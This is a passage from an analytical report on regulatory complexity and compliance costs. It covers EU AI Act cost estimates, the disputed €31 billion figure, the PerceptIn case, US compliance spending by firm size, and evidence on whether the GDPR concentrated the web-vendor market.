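Ellis, Giannetti and Jotikasthira (2026) tried to separate the complexity of bank regulation from its stringency in *The Stringency and Complexity of Post Crisis Bank Regulation*, which covers 21 mostly rich countries from 1995 to 2025. One of their examples of a strict but simple rule is a cap on mortgages as a share of a home's value, which tightly limits borrowing but is easy for banks to apply. An extra capital requirement that regulators set for each bank, with several conditional thresholds, can be just as strict but much more complex.

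Ellis and colleagues gave a language model descriptions of pairs of regulatory changes and asked which had made the rules stricter and, separately, which had made them more complex. When countries adopted changes that were both strict and complex, a measure of how much capital banks would lack in a crisis fell by about 22 per cent over two years. When the changes were strict but simple, the effect faded within a year, and Ellis and colleagues think this was because banks found ways around the rules. The costly changes were those that were complex but not strict, after which bank shares did about 16 per cent worse than the market.

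This is a good reason not to treat complexity as pure waste. An AI law that covers only models above a computing threshold is easy to understand, but a developer might avoid it by training a slightly smaller model. Closing such gaps takes more definitions. The study is less useful on entrenchment because it does not measure banks' market shares. It also defines complexity as the operational and compliance burden a rule imposes, so it cannot test whether hard-to-read text causes that burden.

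### What the scores leave out

All these metrics measure the text of a law, but a firm has to read much more than that. The European Commission's guidelines on the banned practices, which explain only Article 5, run to roughly 140 pages, about as many as the whole Act. Makers of general-purpose models can also follow the code of practice, and sellers of high-risk systems will rely on technical standards that were still unfinished when the EU postponed those sellers' duties. These documents give a firm more to read, but they may reduce how much it has to pay lawyers to interpret the law.

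The metrics can also miss overlaps between laws. A company that sells hiring software in Europe has to comply with the AI Act, the GDPR and national employment law. Katz and Bommarito's system registers an overlap only if one law cites or borrows from the other, and van den Belt and Prakken counted only explicit citations. Two laws that regulate the same software without citing or borrowing from each other therefore look no more complex than two unrelated ones. Other researchers have studied overlap through the number of agencies that regulate the same industry. Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova, cited by Ellis and colleagues, found that splitting regulation among several US agencies raises companies' compliance costs.

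Finally, a law has the same complexity score for every reader, although some find it harder than others. In *Measuring Regulatory Complexity*, Colliard and Georg (2023) give the example of a rulebook that may be very hard for a large bank but easy for a small one that it mostly exempts. They conclude that complexity always depends on who is applying the rule and to what.

### Whether the scores predict costs

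Colliard and Georg have come closest to connecting a complexity score with compliance costs. They treat a regulation as a computer program, in which some words name the things a rule is about, such as "banks", "loans" or "percentages", and others perform operations on them, such as "shall", "if" or "excluding". They count the words that impose a requirement, which is roughly the number of rules, and the different things the text mentions, which is roughly the number of concepts.

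Colliard and Georg tested these counts on 118 finance students at HEC Paris, a French business school. Each student received a bank's balance sheet and nine randomly chosen sets of rules, and had to calculate the bank's risk-weighted assets. The students answered 68.6 per cent of the questions correctly. Adding one rule while keeping the text the same length cut that to 53.8 per cent. Adding one concept raised the average time for a correct answer from 132 seconds to 145. After they accounted for the number of rules, the length of the text had no clear effect on mistakes.

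By these counts, the sentence from Article 72 and its plain version each contain one rule. That result seems better than those from entropy or the Flesch score, because the rewrite removed none of the work the rule requires.

The published version of their research, from 2025, adds evidence from a European Banking Authority survey that asked banks which rules cost them most. The number of rules explained 89 per cent of the differences in cost, and the length of the text almost none, according to HEC Paris' *Why Longer Regulations Aren't Necessarily More Complex* (2026). Large and medium-sized banks were more sensitive to the number of rules, and small banks to the number of concepts. Colliard and Georg suggest that small banks are exempt from many reporting duties but must still pay to understand what the rules mean.

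That last result supports the entry-fee argument. The 89 per cent is harder to interpret. Colliard and Georg treat the number of requirements as a kind of complexity, but ECIPE's *Rules Without End* counts the word "shall" in EU digital laws as a sign of how restrictive they are. If ECIPE's reading is better, the banking result mostly shows that more restrictive laws cost more to obey. Banks also reported these costs themselves, and they have an interest in lighter rules.

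None of this evidence concerns market concentration. The closest work Colliard and Georg cite is by Gutiérrez and Philippon, who argue that growing regulation can explain why new firms in the US have responded less to profitable opportunities since the late 1990s. That weaker response would help incumbents, but the argument concerns the amount of regulation, not how hard it is to understand.

For AI laws, no study appears to have linked a complexity score to costs or market shares. General business surveys give only a weak hint of whether regulation burdens small firms more than large ones. In a European Investment Bank survey cited in Bruegel's *Simplifying EU law*, 65.4 per cent of small and medium-sized firms called business regulation and taxes a serious obstacle to investment, as did 60.2 per cent of large firms. The five-point gap is smaller than one would expect if rules mainly burdened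 small firms. But the survey combined regulation with taxes, and it could not include companies that the rules had deterred from starting.

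## What compliance costs and how it varies with firm size

If compliance works like an entry fee, most of its cost should be fixed and should take a smaller share of revenue as firms grow. People who attribute incumbents' advantage to the price of chips can accept that pattern and still expect compliance costs to be trivial for a company that trains frontier models. Those who blame uncertainty expect costs to be highest where rules are missing or unfinished. Critics of regulatory capture expect the largest companies to spend the least to meet a given requirement, because they already do much of what the law requires.

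No one can yet measure what the EU's AI Act costs the sellers of high-risk systems, because their duties start in December 2027 at the earliest. All the figures are forecasts, and several are based on one 2021 study.

### Which costs are fixed

Some fixed compliance costs arise once per firm and others once per product. A provider sets up a quality management system (written procedures and responsibilities for controlling its own work) once and can use it for everything it sells, which favours companies with many products. It has to write new technical documentation for each product, so that cost is easier to recover on a product with many customers, whatever the size of the company selling it. A large company with a niche tool for ten hospitals therefore gains little from its size when it pays for documentation.

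The table sorts the Act's main duties this way. The amounts come from Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies wrote for the European Commission. Renda and colleagues assumed a system that costs €170,000 to develop.

| Duty | How the cost behaves | 2021 estimate |
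|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Fixed per product, once the firm has a method | No separate figure |
| Data governance | Fixed per product, but higher for larger datasets | €2,763 a year |
| Technical documentation and records | Fixed per product, with regular updates | €4,390 a year |
| Information for customers | Mostly fixed per product; answering queries is variable | €3,627 a year |
| Human oversight | Design is fixed per product; supervising the system in use is variable | €7,764 a year |
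| Accuracy, robustness and security | Fixed per product | €10,733 a year |
| Quality management system | Fixed per firm, apart from staff training | €193,000–330,050 at the start, including the assessment of one product; €71,400 a year |
| Conformity assessment of a single product by an outside body | Fixed per product | €16,800–23,000 |
| Monitoring after sale | The plan is fixed per product; collecting data and reporting incidents are variable | No separate figure |

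Very little of this cost grows with the number of customers. The clearest exception is answering customers' queries, for which Renda and colleagues allowed 30 hours a year, or €960 of the €29,277 total for the five yearly requirements. They probably left out some variable costs, because a tool with a thousand customers will produce more faults to investigate than one with ten. But most of the cost looks fixed, which is consistent with the entry-fee argument.

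A fixed cost such as technical documentation can be higher for a small firm than for a large one. *Simplifying software compliance* (Sovrano, Hine and colleagues, 2025) lists what a provider must record: design choices, training data, the logic of the algorithm, performance, possible biases and measures against risks. Few people have both the legal and the technical knowledge to write this. A large company can have its own lawyers and engineers work on it together, while a start-up usually has only the engineer and must hire a lawyer by the hour.

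### How the Commission's study reached its figures

Renda and colleagues used the Standard Cost Model, a method that many European governments use to estimate the cost of red tape. They listed the activities each duty requires, took the time for each from German government tables, and multiplied it by an hourly wage of €32. They then added the cost of purchases and extra staff. For human oversight, for example, they counted 27 hours of work (€864), €500 of software and a tenth of a data scientist's time (€6,400), for a total of €7,764.

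The five yearly requirements in the table add up to €29,277, or 17 per cent of the €170,000 development cost. Since many firms already test their software and keep records, Renda and colleagues expected the extra cost to fall to €18,629, or 11 per cent, by 2025. They assumed that the IT industry would be the best prepared, avoiding half the cost from the start, while transport companies would avoid about 6 per cent. These figures fit the prediction that technology companies already do much of what the law requires, but they are assumptions, not measurements.

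The 17 per cent figure cannot show whether compliance is harder for small firms, because Renda and colleagues assumed that compliance costs are proportional to development spending. They treated a €340,000 system as two units and assigned it twice the compliance cost of one. On that assumption, a €17,000 system would need only €2,900 of compliance work, although its developer would have to read the same law.

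The study also leaves out the revenue lost while a product waits for certification and the cost of outside legal advice, for which companies reported rates of €250 to €1,600 an hour. A start-up that needed 100 hours of advice would pay between €25,000 and €160,000. That is between nearly as much as the yearly €29,277 and more than five times that amount.

The figures for the quality management system come mainly from one person, Koen Cobbaert, a specialist in health software at Philips. His estimates are for a company with 100 employees bringing one medical device to market. Six of 11 respondents at a workshop thought them the most realistic. A company that already has such a system and only needs to upgrade it would pay €117,750 to €174,800 instead of €193,000 to €330,050. The €71,400 a year covers an audit and one full-time employee.

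To adapt these numbers to smaller companies, Renda and colleagues assumed that half of most set-up and audit costs is fixed and the other half grows with the number of employees. They treated the yearly €71,400 as entirely fixed. A company without a quality management system would pay a fixed €167,100 to €235,625 in the first year, plus €973 to €1,658 per employee.

| Employees | First-year cost | Cost per employee |
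|---|---|---|
| 10 | €177,000–252,000 | €17,700–25,200 |
| 50 | €216,000–319,000 | €4,300–6,400 |
| 100 | €264,400–401,450 | €2,600–4,000 |

A company with a tenth of the staff pays about two-thirds as much. The ratio depends on the half-and-half split, which the study has no data for, and on the assumption that a ten-person firm would need a full-time compliance employee for a single product. Without that employee, its bill would fall by a quarter to a third.

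The Act adopted in 2024 also differs from the scheme that Renda and colleagues costed. They assumed that an outside body would inspect every provider, but the final law lets most providers of high-risk software for sensitive uses, such as hiring, assess themselves. Without the outside audits and reviews, the first-year cost for the company with 100 employees falls to between €187,300 and €287,300. But the Act requires every high-risk provider to have a quality management system, so a firm cannot choose the cheaper option of paying only for its one product.

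Renda and colleagues, working under contract to the Commission, wrote that the set-up cost "may deter new entrants from developing high-risk AI systems" but would affect existing companies less, because they have already decided to invest. They also cautioned against overstating the harm, and expected the difference between small and large firms to become very small in the long run as competition lowered the price of compliance services.

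### The €31 billion claim

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, used the study to produce a much larger estimate. It announced in 2021 that the Act would cost the EU economy €31 billion over five years, and would cost a typical small or medium-sized firm that uses a high-risk system up to €400,000 (Mueller, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*). Haataja and Bryson call the Center "a high-profile US lobbyist" in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*.

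Members of the study team replied in September 2021, in CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act*, that they believed the centre had applied the 17 per cent to all AI investment in Europe. The arithmetic supports them, because their high forecast of that investment for 2021 to 2025 is €182 billion, and 17 per cent of that is €31 billion. But they expected only a tenth of AI systems to be high-risk, and many companies to be doing part of the work already. Allowing for both, they forecast costs of €2.4 billion over the five years, or €4.4 billion with conformity assessments. Neither total includes the cost of setting up quality management systems, so a complete forecast should be somewhat higher.

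CEPS also objected that the centre had counted whole sectors as high-risk, including education, health and finance. In education, the proposal covered only systems that assess students or decide who is admitted.

The reply is less convincing on the €400,000. CEPS wrote that the original numbers were different and that the centre had probably added the €330,000 for set-up to the €71,400 for a year's maintenance. But the same sum is in the study, which gives a total of €401,450 for a company with 100 employees. The centre was wrong to present the top of a range, for a firm with no quality management system, as what a typical small firm would pay. It also assigned the cost to the company that uses the AI system, when the duty falls on the company that sells it.

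The €31 billion cost figure appeared in a headline again in March 2026, in *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* by Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), the head of the industry lobby DIGITALEUROPE.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

The Commission has published the expected savings from its 2025 simplification proposal only as totals. Relief for small and somewhat larger firms, including simpler technical documentation, would save at least €225 million a year, according to Eunews (2025). That is about 15 per cent of the €1.45 billion that Renda and colleagues forecast for compliance and conformity assessment in the EU in 2025. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) gives a figure of up to €5 billion by 2029, but this covers a whole package of digital laws and is a poor guide to savings on AI rules. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the law professor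 Vera Lúcia Raposo calls the resulting changes "more cosmetic than real" because she thinks they mainly bought time.

Estimates of the cost per system vary by a factor of ten. In October 2026 a Korean news site still put it at about €29,300 a year, which matches the 2021 study (송 (2026), in *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담*). Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, attributes a range of €23,850 to €40,400 to the Commission. Standard Intelligence's *Compliance Costs* puts the first year at €350,000 for a small organisation with one high-risk system, and at €2.88 million for a large one with 25. Standard Intelligence appears to sell compliance services, so it has a reason to overstate the costs, but its figure for the small organisation is close to the 2021 range for a firm that starts from nothing. Much of the gap probably depends on whether an estimate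 includes costs per firm or only costs per product.

Standard Intelligence's numbers also imply economies of scale. The large organisation pays €115,200 per system in the first year, a third of what the small one pays. In later years the large organisation pays €72,800 per system and the small one pays €155,000.

Technical standards are another fixed cost, which the 2021 study could hardly estimate because nobody had written them yet. European standards bodies planned about 35 for the Act, and a firm needs six to 12 months to implement one, according to *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website. A given firm will not need all 35, but a company that sells one product has to learn the relevant ones as thoroughly as a company that sells 50.

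### The same bill for three companies

Suppose three companies that sell software for sorting job applications each face a compliance bill of €300,000 in the first year and €71,400 a year after that. The first-year figure is within the 2021 range for a company with 100 employees. The three companies have total sales of €1 million, €20 million and €10 billion.

| Annual sales | €300,000 in the first year | €71,400 in later years | First-year bill adjusted for size |
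|---|---|---|---|
| €1 million | 30% | 7.1% | 18–25% (10 employees) |
| €20 million | 1.5% | 0.36% | 1.3–2.0% (100 employees) |
| €10 billion | 0.003% | 0.0007% | 0.03% (25 high-risk systems) |

The last column is a fairer comparison because it accounts for a ten-person company having fewer people to train and a giant having more products to document. It uses the 2021 formula for the two smaller companies and Standard Intelligence's €2.88 million for the largest. This makes the giant's share ten times as large, but the smallest company's share is still at least 600 times larger than the giant's. Most of that difference is between the €1 million and €20 million companies. The bill is an annoyance for the middle company, which could absorb it in a year if profitable.

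Compliance affects prices less than it affects company accounts. If each customer pays €5,000 a year, the smallest company has 200 customers and its costs after the first year come to €357 per customer. The middle company has 4,000 customers, and its costs come to €18 per customer. Some customers would pay 7 per cent more for a better product. The first year is harder, because the small company needs €300,000 before it can legally sell anything, and a start-up with no sales must raise that from investors. In the entry model used earlier, adding the lower first-year estimate of €264,400 to a development cost of €170,000 would leave room for about five firms instead of nine.

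### The PerceptIn case

Several opponents of state AI laws have cited the self-driving start-up PerceptIn as a company hurt by compliance costs. They compare its budget of $10,000 with an actual cost of $344,000 per deployment. Both numbers come from *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization* (2023) by Wu and Liu, who were the company's chief operating officer and chief executive. Wu and Liu repeated the numbers in the Kennedy School Review's *Why Compliance Costs of AI Commercialization May Be Holding Start-Ups Back*, so the two articles are a single piece of evidence.

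The two numbers do not belong together. The $10,000 was the budget for one pilot project in a European city, which ended up costing $200,000. The $344,000 is an average per deployment. Wu and Liu describe three:

- In China, where no relevant regulations existed, the company had to invent its own testing plan to get approval. It spent $25,000 a month on a test site, or $300,000 a year.
- The European city asked for a plan covering 40 risky situations. PerceptIn had set aside 20 working days and needed 400, because each answer led to more questions.
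- In Japan, winning officials' confidence before applying for operating permits took over two years and $500,000, including promotion and marketing.

The average of these three is about $333,000, so the $344,000 probably includes the Japanese marketing. Other companies might not count that as compliance.

The rules concerned permission to run driverless vehicles among the public, which any government would examine closely, and none was an AI statute or an American state law. When Wu and Liu wrote, the EU's AI Act was still a proposal and Colorado had not yet passed its 2024 law. They compare PerceptIn's compliance costs, 2.3 times its spending on research and development, with the Commission study's 17 per cent, but that study estimated the cost of meeting five requirements for an average AI system, not of ensuring a vehicle's safety. They also describe PerceptIn as still operating, so their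 figures cannot show that compliance costs closed it.

PerceptIn's experience is better evidence for the view that uncertainty causes the harm. Wu and Liu blame "the lack of a standardized AI regulatory framework", and propose a global standard and an agency modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration. Their proposal supports critics of a regulatory patchwork, but not those who want fewer rules. PerceptIn also faced the costs again in each new place. A bigger company entering ten cities would likewise have had to persuade ten city governments, but its advantage would have been having the money to survive a twentyfold overrun.

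Wu and Liu add a simulation in which the fixed compliance cost triples from $200,000 to $600,000. The operating margin of a start-up with $2 million in revenue falls from 13 per cent to minus 7 per cent, while that of a "tech giant" with $20 million falls only from 22 to 20 per cent. Like the R Street Institute's percentages, the result depends on assuming that both firms pay the same fixed cost.

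### What American companies spend on compliance

The best general test uses data on ordinary US firms. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) estimates how much of a firm's wage bill pays for compliance work. It combines government data on the occupations of workers at each workplace with descriptions of the tasks each occupation performs. If a fifth of a safety manager's tasks involved obeying government rules, for instance, a fifth of her salary would count. This method avoids asking companies what regulation costs them, which they have reason to exaggerate.

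Between 2002 and 2014, the average firm spent 1.34 per cent of its wage bill on compliance under a narrow definition and 3.33 per cent under a broad one. The total in 2014 was $239 billion. The share grew by less than a tenth over the period, according to figures in NBER's *Tracking the Cost of Complying with Government Regulation*.

Trebbi and Zhang found that the share of payroll spent on compliance rises with firm size and then falls. In the version of their paper published in the Review of Financial Studies, they report that firms with around 500 employees spend a share about 47 per cent greater than the smallest firms do. Economies of scale appear only above about that size. If compliance were purely an entry fee, the share would be highest for the smallest firms and lower for each larger group. In the first version of the paper, Trebbi and Zhang (2022) found the same peak for individual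 workplaces.

If the smallest firms spend 1 per cent of their wages on compliance, a ten-person firm with a payroll of $600,000 spends $6,000 and, on this curve, a 500-person firm with a payroll of $30 million spends $441,000. The larger firm has 50 times the staff and spends about 74 times as much on compliance.

The measure misses the outside lawyers and accountants that small firms hire, so it may understate those firms' compliance costs. The Cato Institute's *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, a brief on the same research, acknowledges this and cites industry surveys in which outside advisers account for 2.8 per cent of compliance costs in finance and 8.7 per cent in manufacturing. The share is probably higher for very small firms. But even if mid-sized firms hired no advisers, the smallest firms would have to spend nearly half as much on advisers as they do on compliance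 in-house to match the mid-sized ones.

A more serious limitation is that the data cover only existing firms. People who see compliance as a barrier to entry worry about start-ups that gave up on a product after reading the rules, and the data omit them. The curve also averages thousands of rules, many of which exempt small employers. The EU's high-risk duties do apply to a ten-person company, so its costs could well follow the steeply falling line in the 2021 study rather than the American curve.

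Still, the finding shifts concern from the smallest firms to mid-sized ones. Incumbents may face a greater threat from a company with several hundred employees and existing customers than from a ten-person start-up. If AI laws follow the general American pattern, the mid-sized company will spend a larger share of its payroll on compliance than either the start-up or the incumbent.

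## GDPR and market concentration

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the closest precedent for the AI Act. GDPR fines can reach 4 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue. National regulators began enforcing the regulation on 25 May 2018, so economists have had time to study its effect on competition.

People who see compliance as a cost of entering the market would expect small suppliers to close or leave Europe, and large ones to keep the customers they gained. If uncertainty drives the shift towards large suppliers, the shift should be sharpest around the GDPR deadline and weaken once firms learn what regulators will punish. Those who attribute concentration to economies of scale and control of data would expect Google to dominate with or without GDPR. Critics of regulatory capture would expect the largest companies to set the compliance terms for everyone else.

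### What websites did in May 2018

Most of this debate relies on one study, *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022), which examined the outside companies, or vendors, that websites use to sell advertising space, host videos, count visitors or add social media buttons. When someone opens a page, the browser contacts each vendor and often passes on an identifier, which the GDPR treats as personal data. The study recorded these contacts using software that opened the homepages of more than 27,000 popular sites as if from France, in 14 scans between late May and early December 2018.

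The average site used 14.5 vendors just before the GDPR deadline and 12.4 a week after it, a drop of about 15 per cent. Three-quarters of that drop came within days of the deadline.

Johnson and colleagues measured concentration by treating each link between a site and a vendor as one sale. A vendor's market share was its share of all links, so it could lose customers and still gain share. Suppose one large vendor has 60 links and four small ones have 10 each, which gives an HHI of 4,000. If the large vendor loses 6 links and each small one loses 2, the large vendor's share rises from 60 to 62.8 per cent and the HHI rises to about 4,290.

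Something similar happened in 2018. Facebook's presence fell from 49.8 to 45.0 per cent of sites, and Google Analytics, which counts visitors, fell from 78.3 to 72.0 per cent. Many smaller vendors lost proportionally more. The HHI for all vendors rose 17 per cent, from 146 to 171, but had almost returned to its starting point by the end of the year. The last column below covers sites that used both the leading vendor and a rival, then dropped one.

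| Market | Vendors per site after one week | HHI after one week | HHI at the end of 2018 | Sites that kept the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All vendors | −14.4% | +17.3% | +0.6% | – |
| Advertising | −24.1% | +25.3% | +6.3% | 98.9% (Google) |
| Hosting | −9.7% | +2.3% | −1.5% | 74.3% (Google) |
| Audience measurement | −10.9% | +5.8% | −0.2% | 93.5% (Google) |
| Social media | −11.5% | +3.8% | −3.6% | 87.2% (Facebook) |

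The percentage increases are a poor guide to how much competition suffered. The 17 per cent increase was a rise of 25 points in a "market" that combines font libraries with advertising exchanges, which do not compete with each other. American merger guidelines at the time called a market highly concentrated above 2,500 points, and regulators looked harder at mergers that added about 100. Concentration in audience measurement rose by only 5.8 per cent, but that was 239 points in a market already above 4,000.

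The figure for advertising depends on how one measures market share. Sites use several advertising vendors at once, which makes even Google's share look small. When Johnson and colleagues gave each site equal weight, split evenly among its advertising vendors, the HHI rose from 2,371 to 2,717.

### Why the largest vendors gained

Google's share of all links grew from 28.8 to 31.9 per cent in the first week, and Facebook's from 3.4 to 3.6 per cent. Concentration among the remaining vendors fell by 6 per cent, so the overall rise in concentration came from gains by Google and Facebook, not by large vendors in general.

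Few small vendors left the market. The largest vendor to disappear from the data in the first week had served only 78 sites. Consent requests did not drive the rise in concentration either. The HHI rose by 25 points both among sites that used a tool for privacy notices or consent and among those that did not. In a survey of 1,000 popular EU sites that August, none listed its vendors on the first consent screen, so few users could have favoured Google over an unfamiliar vendor.

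The remaining explanation is that websites themselves chose to keep large vendors. Johnson and colleagues suggest they did so because those vendors had better products, or because those vendors complied better and might draw regulators' attention away from the site. Johnson and Shriver quote the saying "Nobody gets fired for choosing IBM" in their slides on the research, *Data minimization & concentration*.

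Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, explain why a site might favour vendors that reduce its legal risk. Outsourcing does not easily remove a site's liability, because the site may be jointly responsible for what the vendor does with visitors' data. A site that cannot judge vendors' practices can reduce its risk by using fewer of them and choosing those with the resources to survive a legal challenge. Keeping data inside one company also creates less legal risk than passing it between companies, which favours a company that sells both advertising and measurement.

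Some other vendors, however, were easier to use lawfully than Google and Facebook. In 2018 neither company had joined the advertising industry's common system for passing on users' consent, so sites had to send each of them a separate signal. This fits the expectation that large companies set their own terms. Sites kept them anyway, which suggests that the products mattered at least as much as ease of compliance.

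Google's size did not protect it from regulators either. *Economic research on privacy regulation* (Johnson, 2023) reports that four EU regulators have ruled Google Analytics illegal because it transfers data to the US. As of September 2022, regulators had issued the seven largest GDPR fines to Amazon, Meta and Google.

### Whose fixed cost it was

The entry-fee argument is about what the supplier pays to comply. In this case, a small vendor could have paid for everything the GDPR required and still lost customers, because the websites chose which vendors to use.

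A fixed cost on the customer's side could produce the same result. Suppose a news site needs €500 of a lawyer's time to check each vendor. If Google's advertising brings the site €40,000 a year and a small advertising network brings €300, the site would pay to check Google and drop the network.

The study cannot separate the effect of the GDPR's complexity from the effect of its strictness. Concentration rose under a law that made each vendor relationship more expensive or risky. Complexity would raise legal fees, but a simple rule could have had the same effect on concentration. For example, a one-sentence rule limiting every site to ten vendors would also have led sites to keep Google and drop their smallest vendors.

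The size of the possible fines seems to have influenced how many vendors sites cut. Three months after the deadline, sites with up to 10 per cent of their visitors in the EU used 2.8 fewer vendors for a French visitor than before, while sites with mostly EU visitors used only 0.5 fewer. Johnson and colleagues think this is because fines depend on worldwide revenue. A site that earns little from European visitors risks as large a fine as a site with the same total revenue that earns all of it in Europe.

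The return of vendors later in the year gives some support to the view that uncertainty was to blame. Regulators waited until November 2018 to clarify when a foreign site counts as targeting people in the EU, and they fined nobody in this industry that year. But sites restored only a third of the links they had cut in the first week. Most of the recovery came from sites adding existing vendors they had not been using before. The HHI returned to its old level even though most of the dropped vendors did not get the same customers back.

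### How far to trust the fading

Johnson and colleagues scanned the sites only once before the deadline and had no clean comparison group, because the GDPR covers foreign sites that target people in the EU and some sites changed how they treated all visitors. The December figures therefore combine the GDPR's effect with other changes in a fast-changing industry, in which vendor use had grown by 6 per cent in the previous year. The researchers consider the first week the best evidence of the law's effect.

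This weakens both the claim that the effect disappeared and the claim that it lasted. If vendor use had kept growing at 6 per cent a year, the average site would have had about 15 vendors by December instead of 14.6. The HHI might also have risen or fallen without the GDPR.

Weak enforcement also makes the 2018 data harder to interpret. Regulators did not fine sites or vendors for these practices until December 2020, when the French regulator, CNIL, fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million over cookies. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR's (In-)Effectiveness* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) notes that campaigners have complained about weak enforcement against large technology firms. The 2018 data therefore show how sites responded to a law that many expected to be stricter than it proved.

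Johnson and colleagues also had no data on prices, so they could not test whether Google used its larger share to charge more. They cite a Wall Street Journal report that Google's and Facebook's revenues grew faster than Europe's digital advertising market in 2018, which would be consistent with a stronger market position but could have other causes.

### The view from California

Peukert and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the GDPR deadline to six months after it, so they could account for existing trends. They collected the data from servers in California, so it mostly covers what an American visitor's browser would contact.

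They also found that Google gained share while losing customers, but its share rose by only 0.3 percentage points from 29.7 per cent, against 3.1 points in the other study. The HHI rose by 16 points from 951, or 1.7 per cent, and showed no clear change when Google was excluded. Part of the gap between the studies probably arises because the two teams visited sites from different places. Three months after the deadline, Johnson and colleagues found that sites used 1.4 more vendors for an American visitor than for a French one.

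Google's gains were also uneven. Its share rose by 1.4 points in analytics and 0.4 in advertising, where vendors handle a lot of personal data, but fell by 1.1 points in video and audio players. Caution about personal data might explain this difference, but a general advantage in paying for compliance would not obviously do so.

The two studies appear to disagree about which sites cut vendors most, but they measured the cuts differently. Peukert and colleagues measured proportional change and found that the 1,000 most popular sites changed little, while less popular sites made most of the cuts. Johnson and colleagues counted vendors and found the largest cuts on sites with large audiences. A site that drops 6 of its 60 vendors has cut more than one that drops 1 of its 5, but by a smaller proportion.

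### Consent and companies with many services

Before the GDPR, economists had proposed another way privacy law could protect large companies. Campbell, Goldfarb and Tucker (2015), in *Privacy Regulation and Market Structure*, modelled a generalist that serves all of a customer's interests fairly well and a specialist that serves a few of them better. In the model, the law requires each company to ask for consent before using a customer's data. Consenting takes the customer about the same effort for either company but brings a larger benefit with the generalist.

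A numerical example shows how this can keep a specialist out:

1. A news portal covers everything a reader wants. A cycling site covers a fifth of it, but better, and the improvement is worth €0.40 a year to the reader.
2. Giving consent is a nuisance worth €1. The reader accepts it for the portal, which is worth €8 to her even if she reads about cycling elsewhere, but not for the cycling site.
3. A company earns €10 a year from a reader's full attention with targeted advertising and €5 without it. The cycling site has a fifth of her attention, so its income falls from €2 to €1.
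4. If the site costs €1.50 per reader to set up, it would have opened without the law but does not open with it. The portal then has the reader's full attention and earns €10 instead of €8.

The consent requirement is a kind of entry barrier, even though customers bear the burden of giving consent and the specialist spends nothing on compliance. Campbell and colleagues find the effect strongest where services are free, because a specialist cannot cut its price to make up for the nuisance.

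The 2018 results do not refute this theory, which concerns companies that ask the public for consent. The vendors mostly dealt with the public through the websites that hired them. Many sites also contacted vendors before anyone had consented, and regulators did little to stop them. A fair test would require a consent rule that regulators enforced.

### After 2020

Two later events came closer to such a test. In August 2020 the European advertising industry's trade body retired the first version of its consent system, and websites that adopted the second version had to review their vendors. Between 10 August and 31 October, the average number of vendors fell 7 per cent and the HHI rose 24 points from 162. In April 2021 CNIL began enforcing a rule that sites must get explicit consent before loading cookies. In the four weeks around the deadline, vendor use fell 3.6 per cent and the HHI rose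 11 points from 179.

By mid-April 2021 the index stood at about 190, some 30 per cent higher than before the GDPR and above its 2018 peak. Concentration then stayed roughly flat until the data end in June 2021. This is better evidence of a lasting rise than anything from 2018, although much else changed in those three years, including that Apple's and Mozilla's browsers had begun to block tracking cookies.

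Some of the rise in 2021 may also come from how it was measured. The scanning software never clicked on a consent button, so it recorded only the vendors that a site contacted without consent. Johnson and colleagues found that this hardly affected their 2018 results, because few sites waited for consent. CNIL's rule required sites to wait, so a site that obeyed it would seem to have dropped vendors that it still used for visitors who consented.

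### The 17 per cent on its own

People often cite the rise in concentration without mentioning that it later reversed. Peukert and colleagues summarise the other study as finding a 15 per cent fall in requests and a 17 per cent rise in concentration, and do not mention the rebound. In their slides, Johnson and Shriver report a rise of 17.3 per cent and conclude that the GDPR often increases market concentration. In the introduction to his 2023 review, Johnson lists higher concentration among vendors as a harm to competition. He does not mention there that most of the increase had disappeared by December, although he does call the fall in vendor use "short-lived".

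*Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), the version published in Management Science, reports the reversal in its abstract. The trade publication AdExchanger also covered it, in *Privacy Regs Like GDPR Hurt Competition In The Short Term, Study Finds*. Johnson told AdExchanger that he "wouldn't say Google and Facebook are wearing party hats", since both had lost business. He also warned against reading the research as an argument that privacy laws should not exist.

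The first week's figures may be the best evidence of the GDPR's causal effect, but judging whether the law entrenched Google also requires the later figures, since a rise that lasts six months is not entrenchment.

### Choosing a safe AI supplier

The AI equivalent would be a bank that passes over a ten-person start-up's CV-sorting tool because a famous company's compliance looks safer. An exemption for small firms would save the start-up money but would not reassure the bank. It could even make the bank more wary, if the start-up then had fewer documents to show.

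The bank would behave like the websites only if it shared the risk of its supplier breaking the law. As a deployer, it has few duties under the AI Act, so it has less reason to worry than a website did. The start-up is itself a provider and has to document a product built on another company's model, so it may well prefer a model maker whose paperwork it trusts. The GDPR's mechanism therefore seems more likely to help established model makers than established sellers of hiring software.

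For regulation to favour large suppliers in this way, buyers must also find it hard to check whether a supplier complies. When the GDPR took effect in 2018, each website had to judge its vendors' compliance itself. The AI Act's assessments and documentation could help an unknown supplier show that it complies, but a cautious bank may not trust a start-up's assessment of its own product.

For concentration to rise this way, customers must also be able to switch suppliers easily. Sites used more than four advertising vendors on average, so they could easily drop one. In small categories where sites tended to use a single vendor, such as customer-service chat, concentration sometimes fell after the GDPR. A company usually needs only one hiring tool, so any shift to larger suppliers would probably happen slowly, as contracts end. But a developer that sends requests to several AI models could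 drop one as quickly as a website dropped an advertising network.

Finally, for the AI Act to concentrate the market as the GDPR did, buyers must expect enforcement. Like the GDPR, the Act ties its largest fines to worldwide revenue, which could make American companies with few European customers the most cautious buyers. If buyers respond as they did in 2018, some will drop smaller suppliers around December 2027, when the first high-risk duties start. The market may become less concentrated again if no fines follow.

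## GDPR and new or small firms

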